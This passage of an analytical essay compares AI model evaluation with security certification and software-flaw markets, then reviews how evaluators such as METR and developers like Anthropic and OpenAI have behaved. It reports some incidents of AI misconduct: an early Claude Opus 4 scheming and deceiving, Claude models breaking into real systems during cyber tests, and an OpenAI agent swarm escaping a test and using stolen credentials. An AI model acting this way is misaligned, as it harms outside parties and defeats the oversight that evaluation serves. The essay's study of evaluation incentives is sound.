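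SOC 2 auditors can also come under pressure from software firms that send them clients. An auditor who depends on such a firm may fear losing it more than losing any one client. In April 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warned auditors about contracts that shift judgement or financial dependency towards the tool provider. AI evaluators could end up in the same position if they relied on a software platform, or on one large developer's recommendations, for most of their work.

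### Underwriters Laboratories

Certification has a better reputation in fire safety. William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, and it began by testing products such as fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. If the laboratory passed a bad fire door, the insurers who relied on its judgement would have to pay for the damage. They therefore wanted accurate tests, unlike TRUSTe's customers, who mainly wanted a seal.

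Steam boilers had followed a similar path earlier in the century. They exploded so often that insurers and others devised ways to certify them. The danger also encouraged engineers to design a safer kind of boiler, which would count as a root-cause fix. Anderson and Fuloria don't give figures for fires or explosions before and after certification, so these examples show that the incentives were sensibly arranged, but not how many lives that saved.

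Even this laboratory's standards missed lock bumping. Anderson and Fuloria blame the vendors' influence, while Grigg thinks the laboratory is a poor model wherever attackers can adapt. Both are probably right. A door that survives a fire test will probably survive a similar fire, but burglars learn which attacks the standard leaves out.

AI evaluators have to consider both accidents and attacks. They can learn a lot about accidents, such as a model deleting files by mistake or giving bad medical advice, by running the model through many typical tasks. Insurers who had to pay for AI accidents might have good reason to fund careful tests, but those tests would probably work better for accidents than for attacks, such as criminals trying to jailbreak a model.

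### Bad incentives or hard measurements?

Some of these failures had little to do with how hard security is to measure. Anyone who opened the PIN terminal looking for a way to attack it could have found the exposed line, and SiteAdvisor's automated systems easily detected hundreds of junk emails. Testers with a stronger reason to look would probably have caught both problems. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine suggest that the payment model is only part of the explanation, because a certifier can take a website's money and still examine the site properly, though it may lose customers to a less thorough competitor.

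Other failures would remain even if every evaluator were honest and well paid. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to appear. An attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson puts the defender's total at 100,000, which would require ten times as much testing, but even then the chance of missing it would be about 90%.)

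Anderson points out that a single repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler eliminates a common type of programming error. Such a root-cause fix would have to be very broad to protect the program. Removing half the bugs would increase the time an attacker needs to find one from one year to about two, while removing 99% would increase it to about a century. A developer whose AI model has a great many undiscovered jailbreaks might therefore gain more from researching what they have in common than from paying an honest evaluator to find another thousand.

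## Did markets for software flaws make software safer?

Markets for software flaws probably made software safer when buyers passed each flaw on to the company that could fix it. But some of the highest bidders wanted flaws kept secret so they could use them. People who hunt for flaws earn money from faulty products, much as AI red-teamers do, and researchers have argued since 2004 about whether the hunting depletes the supply of flaws. If it does, testers gradually eliminate the need for their own work; otherwise, the demand for testing is permanent, even if every tester is honest.

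### Who buys a flaw?

A security flaw is worth money to anyone who can repair it, sell protection against it or use it in an attack.

| Buyer | What usually happens to the flaw |
|---|---|
| The vendor, which makes the software | The vendor repairs it |
| A broker that informs the vendor | The broker's customers get early protection, then the vendor repairs it |
| A broker that doesn't inform the vendor | A few clients learn about it and it stays open |
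| A government agency | The agency may use it for spying or attacks, and it stays open |

Vendors usually buy flaws through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The browser company Netscape started one in 1995, and platforms such as HackerOne now run them for many vendors.

According to Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics*, two early brokers, iDefense and TippingPoint, told their customers about a flaw at the same time as the vendor, so customers could adjust their firewalls before anyone else. Selling this early notice was apparently a good business. Financial Cryptography (2006) quotes the researcher Rainer Böhme, who put the price of a year's subscription at more than ten times the reward for a flaw.

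Buyers who keep flaws secret often pay more than buyers like the Zero Day Initiative, which always informs the vendor. The initiative's Brian Gorenc explained in The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) that $100,000 for a good exploit (working code that attacks through a flaw) is little money to a government that fires missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. eWeek's *Private Software Flaw Sales Leave Dangerous Gaps in Security* reports an estimate by Stefan Frei of the research firm NSS Labs that private sellers offered their clients about 100 exclusive exploits a year.

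Advertised prices can be misleading, though. According to the anonymous website *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a US Justice Department case showed that a broker advertising up to $20 million had paid about $162,000 per exploit. It also explains that a government contract often pays for continued access to a target rather than for a single exploit. A seller with such a contract earns money only while the target stays vulnerable, so it has a much more direct interest in unsafe products than any red-teaming firm does.

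Finding a legal buyer used to be hard. Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) describes a teenager who earned hundreds of dollars for each of about a dozen flaws he sent to iDefense, and a researcher named Miller who tried to sell two flaws, one of them to the government for $50,000. Miller struggled to find buyers, and in one case the vendor fixed the flaw before he could complete the sale. He decided that selling flaws wasn't worth the trouble.

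Wheeler (2013) worried that bidding wars were leaving more and more flaws known only to attackers, and suggested legal limits on selling flaws, like those on organ donation. Without an exemption for bug bounties, such a law would presumably also stop the sales that lead to repairs.

### How a broker can leave users worse off

A broker that pays for flaws gives well-meaning testers a reason to find them before attackers do. But Kannan and Telang (2005) showed in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* that users can be worse off than if nobody bought flaws.

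In one model of a market for software flaws, a tester and an attacker race to find a single flaw, and each works harder the more it expects to gain. A monopoly broker sets what it pays the tester and what it charges users for a warning. The users with the most to lose subscribe, and the broker makes the most money by setting a fee that only a third of users will pay.

Once its subscribers are protected, the broker can leak the flaw. Attackers then target the other two-thirds of users, which makes a subscription more valuable and lets the broker charge more. A broker that doesn't leak can only sell protection against flaws that attackers would have found on their own.

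Kannan and Telang compare brokers with two alternatives. One is a public body that shares warnings for free but doesn't pay for flaws, as the American response center CERT did. The other is a publicly funded buyer that pays testers for flaws and then warns everyone for free. The table applies their formulas to the values used in two of their graphs, assuming that nobody reports flaws without being paid. Losses are in arbitrary units and include subscription fees.

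| Arrangement | Payment for the flaw | Chance that the attacker finds it first | Users' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free warnings, no payment | 0 | 42% | 13.9 |
| Broker that leaks | 7.9 | 22% | 19.0 |
| Broker that doesn't leak | 1.7 | 37% | 12.9 |
| Publicly funded buyer | 6.4 | 25% | 8.4 |

The leaking broker is best at beating the attacker, but its users lose the most because they either pay high fees or suffer attacks that the leak made possible. The broker that doesn't leak helps only slightly, because it has less to sell and so pays testers less. The publicly funded buyer costs taxpayers about 2.4, but the total of 10.8 is still the lowest.

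Free public warnings do better than even the broker that doesn't leak if enough people report flaws without being paid. Paying for flaws is most useful when few people volunteer them.

This result is theoretical and depends on there being only one broker, and Kannan and Telang don't show that any real broker leaked a flaw. iDefense and TippingPoint informed vendors, so they were closer to the broker that doesn't leak. Their model is more useful as a warning about selling protection and information together. An AI evaluator that sells protection to companies using an AI model would also find its service easier to sell after an attack on a company that hadn't bought it.

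Others have also favored buyers that get flaws repaired. techzoom's *Bug Bounty* proposes a "Bug Bounty of Last Resort", a program that would buy flaws on a massive scale and report them to vendors, and compares the program's cost with losses from cybercrime. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (2024) compares bounties with government purchases of flaws and more testing during development. It rates bounties highest, but its scores are qualitative judgements.

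### Auctions, derivatives and insurance

Böhme compared brokers and bounties with other kinds of market, including auctions. In July 2007, a Swiss company launched WabiSabiLabi, an auction site for software flaws. Critics quoted in *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) complained that nobody knew who was running it, and that selling a flaw to the highest bidder was less ethical than getting the vendor to fix it.

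Böhme also suggested contracts that let people bet on whether anyone will find a flaw. One contract might pay $100 if nobody finds a serious flaw in a program by December, and a second would pay $100 if somebody does. If the second trades at $30, the price implies a roughly 30% chance that somebody will find one. Buyers could compare two products by the prices of their contracts, and vendors could use the contracts to insure themselves against the discovery of a flaw.

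An AI version might pay out if someone found a serious jailbreak by a certain date. It would give buyers a measure of safety that didn't come from an evaluator the developer had hired. But somebody would have to decide what counts as serious, and a tester who already knew of a jailbreak could bet on it before reporting it.

Insurers could also pay for careful tests, as they did for fire doors. But Anderson and Moore explain that insurers have been cautious about software because many companies use the same programs, so one flaw can produce thousands of claims at once. AI models would probably cause the same problem, because so many businesses rely on a few of them.

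### Do flaws run out?

Suppose a tester finds a flaw in a widely used program. If he reports it, the vendor will issue a patch, but many users will be slow to install it and attackers will learn about the flaw from the announcement. If he says nothing, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, concluded that reporting reduces the harm from attacks only if:

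chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If public attacks would cost 100 and secret attacks another 20, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 100/120, or 83%. Rediscovery is much less likely than that if a program has a huge number of flaws, as in Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs.

Rescorla searched a government database of reported flaws for signs that the supply was shrinking. He first examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If testers were using up the flaws, reports should have become rarer as each program aged, but he found no reliable decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in reports.

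Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, though Rescorla thought this method exaggerated it. By this estimate, half the flaws would be found in about three years (he gives both 2.5 and 3.5). Even then, he argued, reporting flaws might not be worthwhile, because later harm counts for less than harm today. For reporting to be worthwhile, secret attacks would have to add at least 12% to the harm from public ones if society discounts future harm by 3% a year, and at least 52% if it discounts by 12%. In the example they add 20%, so reporting is worthwhile at the 3% rate but not at the 12% rate.

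The database often didn't record which versions of a program had a flaw, so Rescorla couldn't always tell how old the flaw was. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter got better dates by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD to the version that introduced it. OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security.

They found 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their statistical model predicted a report about every 20 days at the start of the period and about every 42 days by the end. They used it to estimate that testers had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

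Old flaws seemed to be running out, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, and Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had earlier predicted a faster decline. Meanwhile, new code had introduced another 53 flaws.

Reports could also have fallen because fewer people were looking for flaws, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure that effort. This is a serious problem for both sides of the dispute. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of repairs to Mozilla's software rose and fell with the number of people making them. After a security crisis at OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, work on the project tripled and its developers found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016. By a simple count of known flaws, OpenSSL would have looked safer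 when hardly anyone was checking it.

A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports Ozment and Schechter. It examined 263 flaws in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine. The number of flaws per line of code generally fell in both, though the latest versions may look better than they are because testers have had less time to examine them. New code wasn't reliably safer than old code. Firefox also had roughly ten times as many undiscovered flaws per line as OpenBSD, although its developers ran a bug bounty.

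Repeated testing probably leaves fewer and fewer flaws in code that stays the same. But most companies keep adding code, so testers don't run out of work. They don't need to hide flaws or recommend weak repairs to stay in business, which makes deliberate sabotage by the industry less plausible. The steady supply of new code also means that the market for testing can grow while products slowly get safer.

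### Learning from flaws

Both studies count individual flaws, so they may miss the main benefit of finding them. Ariel Waissbein argued in an email exchange with Rescorla that the real gain comes when security researchers learn from their mistakes and find general solutions. In his paper, Rescorla questions the routine search for more examples of familiar flaws, but accepts that research into new kinds of flaw and automatic defenses may well be worthwhile.

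Nearly a quarter of the Firefox flaws whose type was recorded were either buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, or attempts to use memory after releasing it. Shi and colleagues link such errors to C and C++, programming languages that leave memory management largely to the programmer. A general solution such as a safer language, like the new compiler in Anderson's example, could prevent all these errors, while a bounty hunter would have to find hundreds of them separately.

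A bounty hunter has little reason to develop a safer programming language, because vendors pay bounties for finding individual flaws. A vendor that wants root-cause fixes has to fund them another way, perhaps with research grants or its own engineers.

### What a bounty buys

Bug bounties, which pay for private reports of flaws, seem to work best on flaws that are easy to find. Lemos (2015), in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*, reports this result from a model of the market for secret flaws built by researchers at MIT, Harvard, Facebook and HackerOne. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* adds that bounties are especially useful for less mature software, but that paying for better tools shrinks attackers' secret stockpiles more efficiently. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of tools.

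A fixed bounty becomes less attractive as flaws get harder to find. Suppose it pays $1,000 and a hunter initially needs 10 hours to find a flaw, so she earns $100 an hour. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, she will need about 20 hours once half of them are gone, and her pay will fall to $50 an hour. She may well move to a newer product whose flaws are easier to find. The vendor then gets fewer reports and may think its software has almost no flaws left, even though half of them remain.

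The vendor could double the bounty to keep her, but it might have to pay even more because the remaining flaws tend to be harder to find. A vendor that never raises its bounty mostly pays for flaws that an attacker could also have found easily.

Some vendors forbid bounty hunters to publish what they find. Silence protects users while the vendor prepares a patch, but without a deadline the vendor can pay a modest bounty, leave the flaw open and keep its customers from finding out. Hunters may accept these terms because people who report flaws outside a bounty scheme sometimes face legal threats. It is hard to know how often vendors misuse the terms, because the hunters who would know have agreed not to disclose what they found.

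A developer that offers a bounty for AI jailbreaks also has to decide what counts as a new one, because small changes of wording may turn one jailbreak into hundreds. If it pays for every variation, hunters can earn money without discovering anything new, but if it pays only for the first, they have no reason to report variations that still work after the patch. Paying extra for an explanation of why an attack works might help, because the developer needs that to fix the root cause.

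### When AI does the searching

Rescorla's argument depends heavily on rediscovery being rare. In another email exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that in his experience people tended to find the same flaws. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

AI tools may be making rediscovery more common. In 2026 OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, later fixed. If attackers had the same two-in-three chance of finding a flaw, reporting it would be worthwhile whenever secret attacks do at least half as much damage as public ones. Six flaws in one program are a small sample, and an attacker's tools may be better or worse than OpenAI's. But people using similar models will probably find many of the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret offers less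 protection than it did in 2004.

In Kannan and Telang's model, cheaper searching makes both the tester and the attacker more likely to find a flaw first, because the flaw is less likely to stay hidden. A vendor can get ahead of attackers by running AI search tools before release and repairing the flaws they find. Volunteers who maintain free software may find this harder, since an AI tool can produce reports faster than a few people can check them.

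AI tools would probably lower the price of easy-to-find flaws, because a bounty hunter could find more of them in a day. They might have less effect on the price of a rare exploit that the tools still can't find, and governments might pay more for such an exploit if easier ones disappeared.

### Are there infinite ways to break an AI?

Dina reports that Alice's chief executive says there are infinite ways to break an AI. He is probably right about the number of possible attacks, since a model accepts an enormous range of prompts and people can reword a successful jailbreak almost indefinitely. But the model doesn't necessarily have an infinite number of weaknesses, because many attacks can exploit the same weakness, and fixing it would stop them all.

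Ozment and Schechter faced a similar counting problem. Testers often reported several related flaws within a few days, and the researchers usually counted these as one. With AI models, whether the supply of flaws can run out could depend almost entirely on such choices. It will never run out if every prompt counts separately, but it might if prompts that exploit the same weakness count as one flaw.

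A developer could estimate how many weaknesses a model has by asking two red teams to test the same version independently. Suppose each team finds 20 distinct weaknesses. If 10 of them are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's list, which suggests that it found about half of all the weaknesses and that the total is roughly 40. If the teams have only one in common, the estimate rises to 400. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

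Repeating the test after repairs would show whether fewer weaknesses remained. The developer would have to keep the amount of testing constant, because a smaller team might find fewer weaknesses even if the model were no safer. It would also have to retest the old weaknesses, since retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behavior elsewhere.

Even if a model has a finite number of flaws, it could be replaced before testers find them all. After seven and a half years, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was still unchanged from the first version studied, so old repairs continued to protect users. AI developers often replace a model within a year. If the next model has the same weaknesses, testers can keep studying them and developers may eventually fix their root cause, but if the weaknesses are mostly new, testers will have to start again with each release.

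## How have AI evaluators and developers behaved so far?

Some AI evaluators have publicly criticized the developers they work with, but developers control most of what evaluators can see and some of what they can publish. There is little public evidence on whether fees make evaluators lenient. Much of the record concerns METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, and so can't show how evaluators behave when developers pay them.

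### Who funds METR?

METR tests frontier models and reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models' risks are low. Donations pay for this work, and METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or money given at their direction.

METR's rule on donations used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote online that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its total funding.

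Developers still give METR free access to their models, which Barnes listed as a conflicting incentive. A developer that disliked a METR report could make the next test much harder or more expensive.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly for reasons unrelated to money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Friendship could make even an unpaid evaluator lenient, so it is a separate problem from the five incentives described earlier.

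### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If these ties had made METR lenient, we would expect gentle reviews. Several of its reviews of Anthropic in 2026 were not gentle.

| Published | What METR examined | What METR concluded | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Its case that the risk from AI automating research was very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Planned to revise the report |
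| October 20 | Its case that the risk from misaligned models was low | Probably right, but the report was far from adequate | Removed nothing from the review |
| November 5 | A newer case that the risk from automated research was low | Right, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold | Had the right to redact non-public information |
| November 5 | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

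The May verdict is notable because METR repeated it after Anthropic had responded. METR published an original review and an updated one, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which took Anthropic's planned changes into account. In the updated review, METR still did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such models was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic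 could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

In its October and November reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning or raised a warning, but agreed that the risk was low. Such agreement suits a developer fairly well, since it can truthfully announce that an outside evaluator shares its conclusion. But METR may simply have been right about the risk, and an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would hardly have included the criticism or the warning.

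Anthropic also kept working with METR after the critical review in May. In October it gave a METR team access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, that Anthropic provides their hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. We would expect the opposite if developers punished critical evaluators, but this is only one case, and Anthropic was under public pressure to accept more scrutiny.

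Anthropic's announcement says an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it. Accenture's inclusion on Anthropic's list of evaluators is hard to reconcile with that standard, because Accenture's consultants sell services based on Claude.

### What the public didn't see

Under the terms of the November assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did depend on redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

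Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI in its research. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence was ambiguous.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can spot evaluators who are too friendly to developers. She thinks a careful reader of METR's report on the incident could interpret it about as well as she could, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

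Missing evidence can also make a developer look better than it should. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its August risk report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This doesn't show that Anthropic left them out to look better.

Developers withheld much less in other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) five passages left out of the report's public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

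### A few days to test a model

Most evaluators get far less access than METR now has at Anthropic. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. They also tend to get days rather than weeks for an evaluation. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

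A short test can miss faults even if the evaluators are honest and skilled. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears once in every 1,000 attempts, and a team can make 200 attempts a day. The team has a 63% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in five days, and a 98% chance in 20 days. A developer that allows only five days therefore has a 37% chance of getting a clean report on this fault without finding a lenient evaluator.

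Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and identified risks such as model theft, accidental leaks and outsiders keeping access after their work ends. They concluded that developers restrict access because of security worries, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in the subject, but the risks are real. Charnock and colleagues, who are more critical of current practice, also discuss them and think developers could manage most of them with safeguards other industries already use.

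Security can explain why a developer hides a model's internal workings, but it is a weaker explanation for short testing deadlines. A team that can safely use a model for five days can probably use it safely for 20. Developers more likely set short deadlines because longer tests take up employees' time and can delay a release, which Charnock and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

### Did outside findings change any releases?

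According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, though it might have done so without Apollo's advice.

Outside advice can also change how a developer tests its models. METR made recommendations about OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and later published a summary that included OpenAI's follow-up. Better experiments may lead to better decisions, although that is a weaker effect than delaying a release.

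Many of METR's published reviews came too late to delay a model's release. Customers were using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. METR reviewed a version from February 11 and a revised one from March 3, so it probably helped improve the report. The reviews METR published in October and November concerned models from July.

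Customers could likewise keep using Opus 4.6 after METR concluded in May that Anthropic had not made its case. But METR had found a weak argument, not a dangerous fault that the developer then ignored.

Sometimes evaluators help without finding anything themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Without METR's involvement, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

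All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The people whose systems Claude broke into had no part in the testing, so the break-ins were an externality of the evaluation.

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The government institute's report was unflattering to both Anthropic's model and the institute's own methods. A private firm might have found such a report harder to publish, particularly if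 it hoped to work for Anthropic again.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

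The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

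OpenAI disputed this on October 9. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the three had shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that welcomes an outside investigation may still need to limit what its employees tell the investigators, but it can also use vague limits to get rid of employees who are too candid.

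Either way, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Outside teams often learn where to look from employees who know the systems, and some employees may now wait for a lawyer's approval before answering questions. The researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, future evaluations of OpenAI could find fewer faults even if the evaluators are as strict as before.

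### Meta's 27 variants

Developers can also influence what the public learns by choosing which results to reveal. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants of the model on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Dave and colleagues cite this as an example of how evaluators can come to depend on the developers they rank.

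Testing many variants raises the best score even if all are equally good. Suppose 27 variants all deserve a rating of 1,300, but their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer that tests all 27 and reveals only the best can expect a rating of about 1,340. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain may be genuine. Dave and colleagues report a simulation by other researchers in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best rating by about 50 points.

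This resembles a developer hiring ten evaluators and publishing only the most favorable report, except that it can happen with a single honest evaluator. Similarly, if a system card cites two favorable outside evaluations, there could have been two tests or 20.

### What if the evaluator sells extra attempts?

Dave and colleagues also used their simulated AI market to explore what happens when an evaluator earns money from the developers it ranks. The market has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Decisions for developers, funders and the regulator are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

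The evaluator becomes a company, which changes the market in four ways:

- Developers can pay to submit several versions of a model each round and keep the best score. The language models could choose up to ten.
- Developers that pay get early information about new tests, which moves their beliefs about the scoring 70% of the way towards the truth.
- Four of the six developers get extra money to spend on submissions, and the two backed by a large technology company get the most.
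- The evaluator collects the submission fees, along with money from funders.

None of these changes involves the evaluator lying about a score. The first raises the score through luck, as in the Arena example. Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best score from *N* attempts as the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln *N*). This formula overstates the gain when *N* is small. For ten attempts it gives 2.1 standard deviations, while the true figure is about 1.5.

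They ran the language model version only twice, each time comparing it with a matching run in which the evaluator did not sell anything.

| Change when the evaluator sells submissions | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's market share | −3.2 points | −4.1 points |
| Average share of developers' budgets spent on safety | −0.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Market share of Apex, one of the smaller-budget developers | +6.9 points | +9.3 points |
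| Share of Apex's budget spent on safety | −2.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Gap between test scores and user satisfaction | +0.011 | +0.008 |

In both pairs, scores rose slightly relative to what users experienced, and developers spent slightly less on safety. Apex gained customers while cutting its safety spending, apparently because it made good use of the extra submissions. But scores in this simulation are typically around 0.7, so a change of 0.01 is tiny. In ordinary runs, a similar measure of the gap ranged from −0.009 to 0.073, depending on chance and which language model made the decisions.

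The two versions of the simulation also produced different results for competition. With fixed rules, the market became more concentrated over 30 runs, although chance could easily explain the change. With language models, it became less concentrated. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual delay in publishing scores, which maximized the effect of extra submissions. They warn that two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size, so these results are only hypotheses.

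One of those hypotheses can be tested. If paid attempts and early information inflate scores, developers that buy them should do better on the evaluator's tests than on comparable tests from other evaluators. Vals AI licenses practice questions to developers, so researchers could compare licensees' scores on its benchmarks with their scores on others. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would allow a similar comparison. Dave and colleagues cite it as a real case in which a sponsor may learn about a test before its competitors do, but they haven't simulated it.

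### OpenAI buys a testing firm

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find and fix weaknesses in AI systems. OpenAI said more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 trusted Promptfoo's tools, which include a widely used free program for red-teaming. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

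A company that builds an agent on Frontier may now test it with software owned by OpenAI, the developer of the underlying model. OpenAI has a reason to make the test find problems that customers can solve with its other products, and less reason to make it find problems that would send them to a competitor. But it also has reason to want an accurate test, because security failures would hurt Frontier's reputation. And if thousands of customers' tests expose the same weakness, OpenAI can change the model itself, which an independent testing firm can't do.

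OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo doesn't show that anyone has biased a test. Promptfoo's red-teaming program is open source, and OpenAI has promised to keep developing it as open source. Researchers could therefore check for bias fairly easily by running versions from before and after the purchase on the same models from OpenAI and its competitors. If OpenAI's models did better relative to competitors' models on the newer version, that would be a sign of bias.

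### What evidence is missing?

The record is much better on what developers withhold than on what evaluators gain from it.

| Possible source of profit | Evidence so far | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat business from patches | Almost none | Evaluators' recommendations, and whether the same faults return |
| Lenient reports to keep a client | METR's criticism points the other way, but it relies on donations | Paid and unpaid tests of the same version of a model, and records of which contracts developers renewed |
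| Reports that get a release approved | Some evaluators have only days to test a model before its release | The dates of evaluators' reports and developers' release decisions |
| Selling both the test and the remedy | Promptfoo combines the two, but nobody has shown biased findings | Results for the same model from firms that sell remedies and firms that don't |
| Charging for findings that stay secret | Developers withhold important evidence, but it is unclear whether evaluators profit | Contract terms, and how long each attack keeps working on other developers' models |

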